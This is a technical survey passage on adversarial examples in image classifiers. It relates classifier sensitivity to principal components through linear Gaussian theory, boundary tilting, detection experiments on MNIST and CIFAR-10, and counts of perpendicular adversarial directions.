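Let $v_k$ be an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ and $\lambda_k$ the variance along it. Then

$$w\cdot v_k=\frac{\Delta\cdot v_k}{\lambda_k}.$$

The classifier divides the class difference along each direction by the variance in that direction. A gap of 2 between the classes is good evidence if images of the same class typically differ by 1 along that direction, but poor if they differ by 10. The inverse covariance therefore gives more weight to low-variance directions.

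Ordinary principal components are computed without the labels, so they are eigenvectors of the pooled covariance matrix $C=\Sigma+\tfrac14\Delta\Delta^\top$ instead of $\Sigma$. Because $C^{-1}\Delta$ points in the same direction as $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, the weight on each ordinary principal component is also proportional to the class difference divided by the variance.

The adversarial direction is a principal component only if the line between the class means lies along one. That component can have any rank. It comes first if its variance, including the $\|\Delta\|_2^2/4$ that the class difference contributes, exceeds the variance along every other component. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) analyses the case where the images of each class scatter equally in all directions. The best weights are then proportional to $\Delta$, and the adversarial direction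 is always the first principal component.

Ilyas and colleagues use the same Gaussian model to explain vulnerability as a mismatch between two measures of distance. The classifier in effect measures each step in standard deviations of the data, whereas the attacker is limited in ordinary length. They prove that, for a fixed total variance, an attacker penalized in proportion to the length of the perturbation does the least damage when the variance is equal in all directions.

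### A worked example with two pixels

Suppose an image has two pixels, which nearly always brighten and darken together. One hidden axis is their shared brightness, with a within-class variance of 100 and a class-mean difference of 4. The other is the contrast between them, with a variance of 1 and a difference of 2. The pixel axes are these axes rotated by 45 degrees, so each pixel has a within-class variance of $(100+1)/2=50.5$, and the two pixels have a within-class correlation of 0.98.

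The formula gives weights of $4/100=0.04$ on brightness and $2/1=2$ on contrast. The adversarial direction is therefore about one degree from the contrast axis, even though the classes differ twice as much in brightness as in contrast. In the hidden axes, the pooled covariance matrix has variances of 104 and 2 and a covariance of 2, so the principal components are about one degree from those axes. The first component accounts for 98% of the total variance.

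Reading a single direction $u$ and placing the cut-off midway between the classes gives an accuracy of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{|u\cdot\Delta|}{2\sqrt{u^\top\Sigma u}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The score at a class mean is $w\cdot\mu=2.08$, so the push along $u$ that reaches the boundary has length $2.08/|w\cdot u|$.

| Direction | Class-mean difference | Within-class standard deviation | Accuracy | Push to the boundary |
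|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial direction | 2.08 | 1.02 | 85% | 1.04 |
| First principal component | 4.04 | 10.00 | 58% | 26 |
| Second principal component | 1.92 | 1.02 | 83% | 1.04 |
| Better pixel | 4.24 | 7.11 | 62% | 1.44 |
| Other pixel | 1.41 | 7.11 | 54% | 1.50 |

For scale, images typically lie about 10 units from their class mean. The push of 26 depends heavily on the one-degree turn of the components. Along the brightness axis, the push would be $2.08/0.04=52$.

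Whether one direction outperforms another can depend on whether we compare push length or accuracy. The better pixel needs a push about as long as the adversarial direction does, but its accuracy is close to that of the first principal component. The other pixel is less accurate than the first component, yet it needs a push only about one seventeenth as long.

Accuracy along a direction also depends on whether one fits a new classifier to the projected images or feeds them to the original one. With only the other pixel, the original classifier would be right just 46% of the time, which is worse than guessing. It uses that pixel to subtract the shared brightness from the better pixel, so its weight there has the opposite sign to the class difference. Once the projection removes the better pixel, the subtraction no longer helps.

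A direction can also be more accurate than the leading component and still be a minor mode of variation. The adversarial direction is 27 points more accurate than the first component, but it is about two degrees from the second and accounts for only 2% of the total variance. The second component would have been almost as accurate, and finding it doesn't require training a classifier. Higher accuracy than the leading components is therefore weak evidence that adversarial directions are not modes of variation.

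Adversarial training moves the weights back towards the class-mean difference. In a slightly relaxed version of the problem, Ilyas and colleagues prove that the robust classifier learns the correct means but replaces each variance $s$ with

$$\frac{s}{2}+c+\sqrt{cs+\frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $c$ is zero without an attack and positive with one. With $c=1$, the variances of 100 and 1 become 102 and 2.6. The weight on contrast falls from 50 times the weight on brightness to about 19 times. Accuracy drops by about one percentage point, and the shortest push grows from 1.04 to 1.10.

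In higher dimensions the conflict can be much worse. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) describes Gaussian classes for which the most accurate classifier is wrong almost half the time under attack, while a classifier confined to a well-chosen subspace keeps a low error rate. The difference between these classes outside the subspace is spread over many directions.

### Tilted boundaries

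The optimal classifier in the two-pixel example is vulnerable because low-variance directions help it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a classifier can also be sensitive to such directions for no benefit. They start from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each image to the class with the closer mean and so has weights $\Delta$. They treat it as the least vulnerable classifier and measure how far any other has tilted by the angle $\delta$ between its weights and $\Delta$. If the boundary passes through the midpoint between the means, its distance from each mean is

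$$\frac{\|\Delta\|_2}{2}\cos\delta .$$

With the two pixels, the nearest-centroid classifier is 60% accurate and its boundary is 2.24 from each mean. The optimal classifier's boundary is tilted 62 degrees from that one, which raises accuracy to 85% and shortens the distance to 1.04.

Tilting further costs little if the data barely vary in the direction of the tilt. Along a direction with no variance at all, no prediction changes however steep the tilt, as long as it stays short of a right angle. For Gaussian data with variance $v_z$ along the tilt and $v_\perp$ across it, tilting from angle $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the label of a fraction

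$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_2\right)-\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v_\perp}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

of the images. Tanay and Griffin give the case $v_\perp=1$ and $v_z=10^{-6}$. Tilting from 9 to 81 degrees relabels only 0.2% of the images, but it brings the boundary to about a sixth of its former distance.

They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST with linear support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes. As they weakened regularisation, a penalty on large weights, the tilt angle grew from 4 to 83 degrees. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so part of the tilt improved accuracy and the rest was overfitting. With the weakest regularisation, low-variance components dominated the tilt, and the perturbations became faint and noisy, like those that fool deep networks.

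At the best setting, the SVM used directions at right angles to $\Delta$ roughly in proportion to the standard deviation of the images along them. A good classifier for real images therefore need not put most of its weight on the least variable directions. Whether it should depends on how much class information those directions hold.

Rescaling the data can remove the protection. Tanay and Griffin whitened the digits, scaling every principal component to equal variance, and then trained a regularised SVM. It misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but a perturbation of length on the order of $10^{-18}$ was enough to change its prediction. Rounding errors had left a tiny variance in components that should have had none, and whitening magnified it enormously.

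They proposed tilting as an alternative to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation that tiny changes add up over many inputs. When they enlarged the digits from 28 to 200 pixels a side, the perturbation that fooled an SVM on 99% of test digits grew roughly in proportion to the side length and looked no fainter. Extra pixels alone did not make the classifier more vulnerable, although enlarging an image adds little new information.

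Tanay and Griffin also suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks come mostly from this kind of overfitting. The projection results of Jetley and colleagues and the retraining result of Ilyas and colleagues are evidence against this, because directions produced purely by overfitting would not help classify new images.

### Useful features made from weak ones

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for both kinds of tilt among linear features. For a weighted sum $a^\top x$, scaled to unit variance, the correlation with the label under the worst perturbation splits into two parts:

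$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\sqrt{a^\top C a}} .$$

The first term is the feature's usefulness, and the fraction in the second term is its non-robustness. Here $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the attacker's norm. If the attacker's norm is Euclidean, its dual is also Euclidean. For a principal component, the fraction is one divided by the standard deviation of the data along that component.

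Goh plotted the robustness and usefulness of every principal component of the truck and frog images in CIFAR-10. The components with fine detail were less robust and less useful. No single component was both very useful and non-robust, so useful non-robust features have to be combinations of components.

One of Goh's constructions sums many weak, fragile components, each with the sign that agrees with the label. Suppose 100 uncorrelated components have the same small standard deviation and each has a correlation of 0.05 with the label. Their sum has a correlation of $0.05\times\sqrt{100}=0.5$ and is as fragile as each component. The weights $\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$ give a similar sum, so an adversarial direction can combine hundreds of minor components, none of which is very predictive alone. That one direction would then preserve as much accuracy as hundreds of principal components, even though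 all its information came from them.

The other construction is the mixture mentioned earlier, which combines a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. For example, a component with standard deviation 4 and correlation 0.5 can be mixed in the ratio 1 to 9 with an unrelated component of standard deviation 0.1. The correlation barely changes, falling to 0.49, but the non-robustness rises from 0.25 to 2.2. The mixture therefore tilts the boundary without improving accuracy, whereas the sum of weak components tilts it and does improve accuracy.

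Either construction can produce a large gradient along a minor component, so distinguishing them requires a retraining test rather than a measurement of sensitivity. Goh described finding a definition that separates the two as an open problem.

### Directions in which the data do not vary

Useless sensitivity can also be left over from before training. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a network with one hidden layer of $m$ neurons,

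$$N(x)=\sum_{i=1}^m u_i\max(0,\,w_i\cdot x).$$

They assumed that every training image lies exactly in a linear subspace, which leaves $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions unused. Training updates only the weights $w_i$. Each step adds a linear combination of training images to $w_i$, so the component of $w_i$ orthogonal to the subspace keeps its random initial value.

Those leftover parts make the network sensitive. If $k$ neurons are active for an image in the subspace, and the starting weights have the standard variance $1/d$, then with high probability the part of the gradient outside the subspace satisfies

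$$\sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}}\ \le\ \big\|\Pi_\perp\nabla N(x)\big\|_2\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}} .$$

Melamed and colleagues report that 216 principal components hold 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in the span of those components and half the neurons were active, the part of the gradient outside that span would have a length between 0.48 and 0.96. For a network output of 3, a linear estimate is that a perturbation of 3 to 6 units outside the span would reach the decision boundary. By comparison, an image whose values are around 1 has a length of about 55.

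A large gradient does not guarantee that the label changes, so Melamed and colleagues construct a perturbation that provably changes it. They add up the leftover weights of the neurons with negative $u_i$ and subtract those of the neurons with positive $u_i$. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so this sum raises the inputs of the negative neurons and lowers those of the positive ones. Its direction is the same for every image, so it is a universal perturbation up to its length. But the proof requires $\ell\ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden neurons when the input has 3,072 dimensions. Melamed and colleagues regard this condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and the bounds on the gradient hold without it.

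These directions depend only on the starting weights, so they contain no information about the classes and a second model could learn nothing from them. The theorems explain why networks can be sensitive to patterns absent from the data, but not why adversarial perturbations help train new classifiers.

Ordinary training choices can also shrink the leftover weights. Starting with smaller weights reduces the gradient outside the subspace proportionally. With learning rate $\eta$, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on squared weights multiplies the leftover weights by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ over $T$ steps. If $\eta=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.0005$, less than 1% would remain after 100,000 steps. Melamed and colleagues tested the effect of starting weights in a three-layer network, using MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. Smaller starting weights in the first layer made attacks outside the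 subspace harder but had almost no effect on attacks within it.

This kind of vulnerability is avoidable even when the data are low-dimensional. If the data span only some directions of the space, many classifiers are equally accurate and differ only in their weights along the other directions. The vulnerability comes from which of these classifiers training reaches. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (2018) proves for linear models that gradient descent can reach a highly vulnerable one. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) analyses a mixture of Gaussians on a low-dimensional manifold and proves that the most accurate classifier can also be the most robust to attack.

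### Weights that follow the principal components

A network's sensitive directions can depend on the training images, and not only on the starting weights, even when the labels are random. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) proved in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* that, for Gaussian images with mean zero and random labels, the covariance matrix of the first-layer weights after training has the same eigenvectors as that of the images.

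The proof uses symmetry. Suppose we reverse the sign of every image's coordinate along one principal component. This does not change the distributions of the images, the random labels or the starting weights, so it does not change the distribution of the trained weights either. But it would change the sign of any correlation between the weights along this component and those along another, so any such correlation must be zero.

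Measurements on CIFAR-10 agreed with the theory. In a small convolutional network, the first-layer filters stayed closely aligned with the principal components of image patches throughout training, whether the labels were real or random. Maennel and colleagues suggest that real labels make little difference because a small patch, such as 3 by 3 pixels, contains almost no information about the class.

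Starting weights with equal variance in every direction already satisfy the definition of alignment, so shared eigenvectors do not mean that the weights are largest along the leading components. The size of the weights along each component is more informative. It first rose and then fell as the standard deviation of the data increased.

A linear model reproduces this shape. Hacohen and Weinshall (2021), in *Principal Components Bias in Over-parameterized Linear Models*, proved that the weights of a wide linear network with $L$ layers approach their best values separately along each principal component. Early in training with learning rate $\eta$,

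$$w_j^{(t)}\approx(1-\eta L d_j)^t\,w_j^{(0)}+\big[1-(1-\eta L d_j)^t\big]\,w_j^{\mathrm{opt}},$$

where $d_j$ is proportional to the variance along component $j$. With the two pixels, the network would learn the first component about 53 times faster than the second, although the second is far more useful. Where the variance is zero the weight never leaves its starting value, as in the subspace theorems.

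With random labels, the only difference between the classes along a component is sampling noise, which is proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$. Dividing by the variance gives a best weight proportional to $1/\sigma$. A network that starts from zero and has not finished learning therefore has typical weights proportional to

$$\frac{1-e^{-c\sigma^2}}{\sigma},$$

where $c$ grows with training time. This expression rises while $\sigma$ is small, because training has barely begun along those components, and falls once $\sigma$ is large. The peak is near $c\sigma^2=1.26$, so longer training shifts it towards components of lower variance.

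A classifier trained on meaningless labels can thus be most sensitive to components in the middle of the ranking. So a peak there in the measured spectra of adversarial perturbations would not be enough to show that the perturbations carry class information.

### What carries over to deep networks

Convolutional networks partly share this order of learning. Hacohen and Weinshall trained 100 of them on five classes of small mammals and, during training, tested them on images projected onto the leading principal components. Accuracy with only the first 1 or 10 components peaked after a few epochs (passes through the training data) and then declined, while accuracy with 100 or 1,000 kept rising. The networks relied on the leading components early on and later learned to use minor ones. Linear approximations of such networks suggested that the weights on many of the lowest components hardly changed.

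Tilting has a less certain counterpart in deep networks. In *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), Tanay, Andrews and Griffin deliberately tilted a trained network without changing its test accuracy. This shows that deep networks can have this weakness, but not that ordinary training produces it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilt along low-variance directions, which would keep gradients closer to the data manifold. However, sensitivity outside the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples, because Stutz and colleagues (2019) also found them on the manifold, in experiments cited in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

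A linear classifier with two classes has exactly one adversarial direction, and no perturbation perpendicular to it ever reaches the decision boundary. This does not carry over to neural networks. Paiton and colleagues searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found the boundary nearby in dozens of mutually perpendicular directions. For ordinarily trained networks, the perturbations became noticeable only beyond the fiftieth direction. The distance to the boundary grew slowly as they added directions, and the boundary was curved. One weight vector divided by variances cannot describe such a network, although the formula may still be a fair approximation close to a single image.

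Melamed and colleagues leave open whether their result extends from flat subspaces to curved manifolds. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a theorem of Anders and colleagues (2020) that, for manifolds in general, one can add to a network a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold but has almost any chosen gradient in directions off it. In the 2026 paper's experiments, however, this part of the gradient in trained networks was far from arbitrary and highly informative.

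## Measurements against the principal components of images

The linear theory predicts which principal components of its training images a classifier should be most sensitive to. Deep networks are not linear, so researchers have measured their sensitivity directly. The first measurements came from attempts to detect attacks, and one striking early result turned out to depend on a peculiarity of one dataset.

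### A perturbation in principal-component coordinates

Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the principal components as unit vectors, with variances $\lambda_1\ge\dots\ge\lambda_n$. Any perturbation $\delta$ is a weighted sum of them:

$$\delta=\sum_{j}\beta_j v_j,\qquad \beta_j=v_j\cdot\delta,\qquad \|\delta\|_2^2=\sum_j\beta_j^2 .$$

The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the distance that the perturbation moves the image along component $j$. The squared coefficients add up to the perturbation's squared length, so $\beta_j^2/\|\delta\|_2^2$ is component $j$'s share of that squared length.

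Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, uses absolute values instead. The coefficients for each image $i$ are first divided by the largest of them, which makes different images comparable, and then added up over all images:

$$p_j=\frac{\sum_i b_{ij}}{\sum_k\sum_i b_{ik}},\qquad b_{ij}=\frac{|\beta_{ij}|}{\max_k|\beta_{ik}|} .$$

Summing absolute values gives more weight to large numbers of small coefficients than summing squares does. Suppose a perturbation has a coefficient of 6 on each of 600 components and 1 on each of another 2,400. The 2,400 components account for 40% of the sum of absolute values but only 10% of the squared length.

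Either share needs to be compared with a baseline. Random noise falls equally on all components, so a group's expected share is the fraction of components in it. Pfrommer and colleagues reported that the first 620 of CIFAR-10's 3,072 components hold 99% of the variance. Random noise would therefore have about 80% of its total on the other 2,452, so a large share there does not mean that a perturbation favours them.

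Whitening, which Tanay and Griffin applied to MNIST digits, instead measures how unusual a perturbation is. Adding $\delta$ changes a whitened coefficient by $\beta_j/\sqrt{\lambda_j}$, which is the push measured in standard deviations of the data. If images have a standard deviation of only 0.001 along a component, a push of 0.01 is ten standard deviations, even though nobody could see it. Whitened coefficients can therefore be very large on components that contain almost none of the perturbation's length.

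### The border pixels of MNIST

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, built a detector that measures the variance of an image's whitened coefficients on only the lowest-ranked components, such as those from the 2,500th onwards in CIFAR-10 and from the 700th of 784 in MNIST. This variance was usually higher for adversarial images than for clean ones. The percentages below give the chance that a random adversarial image has a higher variance than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The iterative attack takes many steps, each a tenth the size of the FGSM step.

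| Dataset | FGSM | Iterative attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet | 100% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 92.8% |
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |

On MNIST, every FGSM image had a variance more than 10 billion standard deviations above the average for clean digits. A gap that large suggests a problem with the scale.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reproduced the MNIST effect with a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong label. They traced the effect to the pixels at the border of the images. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so these pixels are zero in almost every image. The lowest-ranked components consist mainly of border pixels, and the last 74 together hold less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance. An attack that turns the border very slightly grey therefore produces very large whitened coefficients,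 as would any other change to the border, including one that the network ignored.

CIFAR-10 photographs have no such empty border, and Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images on them. The size of the attacks and the choice of measure probably explain the conflict with the table. An FGSM step of 10/255 on all 3,072 values has a length of about 2.2, and Hendrycks and Gimpel's iterative perturbations had a length of about 0.43 in a related test. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network with perturbations averaging 0.17 in length. Carlini and Wagner also averaged the absolute coefficients without whitening them, which makes small changes on minor components harder to see.

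Both teams measured whole images rather than the perturbations alone. An image's own coefficients on the leading components are so large that they hide whatever the perturbation adds, so finding no difference there is not evidence that perturbations avoid those components.

Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, computed principal components separately for each image, treating its 224 rows of pixels as the data. They rebuilt the image from fewer and fewer components until the network's label changed, then recorded the number of components at that point and the network's confidence in the original label. Using these two numbers, a simple classifier told adversarial from clean ImageNet pictures with an average accuracy of 93.36%, even for networks and attacks it had not trained on. Some of this success may come from the confidence value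 alone, because attacks such as DeepFool stop just past the decision boundary. The components also describe how the rows of one picture resemble each other, which is not directly related to how pictures differ across a dataset.

### Attacks confined to the leading components

Hendrycks and Gimpel had also tried to construct adversarial images that their detector would miss. They found none for MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. This could mean that adversarial perturbations depend on the minor components, or only that the search was too weak.

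Carlini and Wagner's experiments on MNIST favour the second explanation. They attacked a defence in which the classifier receives only the first $K$ principal components, so that changes to the others have no effect. Among small fully connected networks, the hardest to fool used 25 components. Fooling it took perturbations nearly three times as large as those needed for a network that used all 784. But almost any ordinary convolutional network with no defence was even harder to fool.

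A convolutional network trained on images projected onto the first $K$ components reached 99% accuracy when $K$ was at least 25, but it was no more robust than a network with the same architecture trained on full images. The successful perturbations changed only the leading components, so the detector based on minor components could not detect them.

As in the projection tests, the network stayed vulnerable along the directions it still used, so adversarial perturbations do not depend on low-variance directions. But this does not show where the shortest perturbation lies when a network sees the whole image and the attacker can change any part of it.

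### Where the spectrum peaks

Mouton measured this by separating the perturbation from the image. The study used convolutional classifiers trained on four tasks: CIFAR-10 without altered copies of the images, CIFAR-10 with them, SVHN, and CINIC-10, which is larger than CIFAR-10 but has the same format. For each task, Mouton took the networks with the best, median and worst test accuracy, and used a modified DeepFool to find short perturbations for 10,000 images per network.

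| Principal components | Share of image variance | Share of perturbation (absolute values) |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | 70% | Under about 1% |
| Middle | 29% | Most of the rest, with the highest share per component |
| Lowest | 1% | Generally 40% to 80% |

Mouton concludes that adversarial perturbations do not lie along the directions of highest variance. The group totals alone are weak evidence for this, because the leading group contains few components. In CIFAR-10, 216 components hold 95% of the variance, so the leading group, which holds 70%, must contain far fewer. If it contained 20, random noise would also have a share of under 1% in that group. The shares for individual components are stronger evidence, because their curve peaked in the middle group in every case.

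The total for the lowest group is large because the group has so many components, so it needs the same correction. In CIFAR-10, random noise would have an 80% share in this group, so a share of 40% to 80% is no more than chance would give. At 40%, an average component among the first 620 would have about six times the share of an average lower one, and at 80% the two would be equal.

The results of Fawzi and colleagues and of Pfrommer and colleagues had together suggested a peak in the middle components. Such a peak does not establish that these components carry class information, as the linear model with random labels showed.

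The three networks for each dataset had similar spectra, apart from small differences in some of the least accurate ones. Mouton suggests that this fits with the tendency of perturbations made for one network to fool another. But a spectrum does not include the signs of the coefficients. Reversing the signs of coefficients that account for half of a perturbation's squared length produces a perpendicular perturbation with exactly the same spectrum. Two networks can therefore have identical spectra without sharing any adversarial directions.

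### Distances measured within the leading components

The distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary is called its margin. Mouton tested whether networks with larger margins make fewer mistakes on new images, using networks from a public competition on predicting test accuracy. The competition's score, expressed as a percentage, measures how much information a quantity gives about which network generalises better once the training settings are known. Ordinary margins scored 5.70 on average. When the search for the boundary could move only along leading principal components, the score rose to 28.13, compared with 16.66 for margins measured in hidden layers.

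On most of the tasks used for tuning, the best number of components was between two and five. In two tasks, Mouton also confined the search to blocks of ten components from further down the ranking. The margins became steadily less predictive as the blocks moved down, and in one of the two tasks their correlation with test accuracy eventually turned negative.

The confined perturbations were clearly visible. In CIFAR-10 pictures, they blacked out important parts of the object or changed its colour. In Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, they added faint sleeves to some items before the network relabelled them as pullovers or shirts.

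A likely explanation is that new photographs differ from the training images mainly along the leading components. A boundary that is close to the images in those directions will cause errors on ordinary photographs, but one that is close only along low-variance directions will cause few, as with tilted boundaries in linear models.

Mouton also describes a case where the method would fail. Suppose two classes differ by having $+1$ or $-1$ in one input value, while all the other values are noise with a standard deviation of 10. The first principal component then contains mostly noise, and the boundary is extremely far away in that direction, even for a perfect classifier. The competition results suggest that natural images are not usually like this. Even so, confined margins scored just 4.80 on one task. The networks in that task differed from those in another task, where the method scored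 much higher, mainly in lacking batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training.

### Inputs grown from noise

A network also assigns classes to inputs that look nothing like photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* defines a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all inputs that a network places in the class with over 90% confidence. To draw a sample from it, one starts with an image of uniform random noise and follows the gradient that raises the class probability until it passes the threshold. The size of the set is then estimated with the participation ratio of the samples' covariance matrix:

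$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If $k$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective dimension $d$ equals $k$. For a CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy and no robustness to attack, the samples had about 3,060 effective dimensions out of 3,072. Natural images of one class had about 10. Across 18 networks, the samples for more robust networks had fewer effective dimensions, but those for the most robust network still had about 250.

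These samples were made from random noise rather than by slightly perturbing photographs, which explains much of the participation ratio of 3,060. Uniform noise between 0 and 1 has a variance of $1/12$, or 0.083, in every direction, and therefore a participation ratio of 3,072. The covariance eigenvalues of the non-robust networks' samples formed a narrow peak around 0.1, so the samples were still close to the noise they started from. The figure of 3,060 means that a small change to almost any image of static can make the network confidently classify it as a cat, not that the network recognises cats by 3,060 features.

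The same paper's experiment with CLIP, a model that matches images to text, supports this reading. With full-size inputs, the effective dimension exceeded 135,000 out of 150,528. It was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", so it depends more on how the network treats noise than on the content of a concept.

The paper also compares the leading directions of the samples with the principal components that hold 90% of the variance in natural images. For ordinary networks, the alignment was about what one would expect by chance. This is unsurprising because their eigenvalues are all nearly equal, so the order of the directions depends on sampling noise. The result for robust networks is more informative because their samples vary much more in some directions than in others. Their alignment was still only slightly above chance, although samples for a few classes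 with roughly 80 to 140 effective dimensions were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

When the starting points were photographs instead of noise, the distances to a class's set were slightly shorter, and the networks ranked in nearly the same order. This supports using noise to compare distances, but the check did not test alignment with principal components. The near-chance alignment measured from noise therefore doesn't contradict Mouton's spectra, which describe the shortest perturbations of real images.

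### Weights and low-rank structure

Another approach is to compare a network's weights with the principal components directly. In most networks this is possible only for the first layer, because later weights act on activations rather than pixels. *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability* (Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar, 2025) uses an architecture that avoids this problem. One part of the network opens and closes gates, and the other computes the output along the open paths. The first part is linear up to the gates, so every gate, at any depth, has a single weight vector in pixel space.

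On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, these vectors aligned more with the top principal components after standard training than after adversarial training. This seems to contradict the linear theory, in which adversarial training shifts weight towards high-variance components. The result and the theory may not be comparable, though, because a gate's vector determines when a path opens and is not the gradient of a class score. Rao and colleagues also measured alignment as a plain dot product, which is larger for longer weight vectors even if they point no closer to the components. They found that adversarial training moved the gates' switching points farther from the data, so attacks flipped fewer gates. This could provide robustness without a closer match to the principal components.

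Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, studied structure within single images. A colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, treated as a 32-by-32 matrix, is approximately low-rank because the first few of its 32 singular components hold most of its energy. The researchers added noise that altered only the singular values, which keeps the image within its existing row and column patterns, and compared it with equally strong noise that was independent at every pixel or constant along rows or columns. A ResNet-56 with batch normalisation lost much less accuracy from the noise that altered only the singular values.

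Their explanation is that batch normalisation can magnify a tiny difference between a low-rank input and a nearby full-rank one. They prove that this magnification can grow exponentially with depth, even if every layer's weights only rotate the data. But the proof covers worst cases, and in simulations they found no such growth for randomly chosen pairs of nearby inputs. The theorem also concerns the rank of a matrix with a different input in each row, whereas the experiments concern the rank of a single image.

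Rank alone doesn't explain the results either. Noise along rows or columns often left the effective rank unchanged or lowered it, yet it did more damage than noise within the image's own patterns. The experiments suggest that networks tolerate changes to patterns already in an image better than they tolerate new patterns. It is less clear whether adversarial perturbations work the same way, because all of this noise was random and the patterns came from each image rather than from the dataset.

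### How many adversarial directions one image has

A spectrum averages over many perturbations, usually only one per image. Paiton and colleagues searched 100 CIFAR-10 images for more perturbations, each at right angles to those already found for that image. They reached 50 for every image and stopped there to limit the computation, so the true number may be higher.

For a linear classifier with ten classes, this search would find only nine directions if pixel values had no limits. Any directions beyond those nine depend largely on the curvature of the boundary. The table gives the accuracy of two networks with the same architecture when perturbations along a given direction are limited in length. For scale, a uniformly mid-grey image has a length of about 28.

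| Training | Length | 1st direction | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.1 | 51.4% | 62.9% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Standard | 0.25 | 1.9% | 4.8% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
| Standard | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.5 | 65.4% | 84.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Adversarial | 1 | 36.3% | 54.5% | 65.4% | 73.6% |
| Adversarial | 2 | 2.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 17.3% |

With standard training, a perturbation of length 0.25 along the tenth direction fools the network almost as often as one along the first. Adversarial training moves the decision boundary farther away in all ten directions without removing any of them.

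The count depends on the dataset. On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the test images. Most MNIST pixels are at or near the limits of the allowed range, so moving along many directions exceeds that range before reaching a decision boundary. These limits also caused errors in earlier counts. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) constructed perpendicular perturbations and then clipped pixel values outside the allowed range. Paiton and colleagues repeated this on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair was still perpendicular after clipping.

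The choice of these 50 directions is partly arbitrary, which is the first problem with treating them as a list of 50 features. Paiton and colleagues also sampled random mixtures of the directions and usually found the boundary at similar distances, which grew smoothly as they included more directions. They excluded mixtures that left the valid pixel range, which were up to 60% of the samples for the ordinary network. When the boundary is almost equally close in many directions, small differences decide which one the search finds first, and that choice determines all the later ones.

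Even a single feature can produce many perpendicular adversarial directions. Suppose the label depends on one feature whose gradient is $g$, and choose $m$ perpendicular unit vectors $u_1,\dots,u_m$ that share it equally:

$$\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m u_i,\qquad g\cdot u_i=\frac{\|g\|_2}{\sqrt m}.$$

To first order, a step along any $u_i$ reaches the boundary at $\sqrt m$ times the shortest distance. With $m=50$ the step is about 7 times the shortest distance, and a perturbation of that size is often still too faint to notice. Paiton and colleagues' search largely avoids this case because it takes the shortest direction first. Attacks that start from random points don't avoid it, so the nearly perpendicular perturbations that Mądry and colleagues found around one image need not correspond to different features.

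Requiring the directions to be perpendicular also distorts the features. If the gradients of two features are 30 degrees apart and the search finds the first exactly, the next direction can contain only the part of the second gradient that is perpendicular to the first. That part points 60 degrees away from the second gradient, so a picture of it could misrepresent the second feature. Principal components have the same limitation, because they must be perpendicular even when the underlying causes of variation are not.

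Different directions around an image can lead to different mistakes. Paiton and colleagues found several wrong classes within the first 50 directions of a typical image, and adversarial training increased the variety of these classes for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A researcher who displays only the shortest perturbation sees just one of these mistakes. Comparing the whole space spanned by the directions avoids an arbitrary choice of axes, but it does not separate the features whose gradients lie within that space.

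## Directions shared across images

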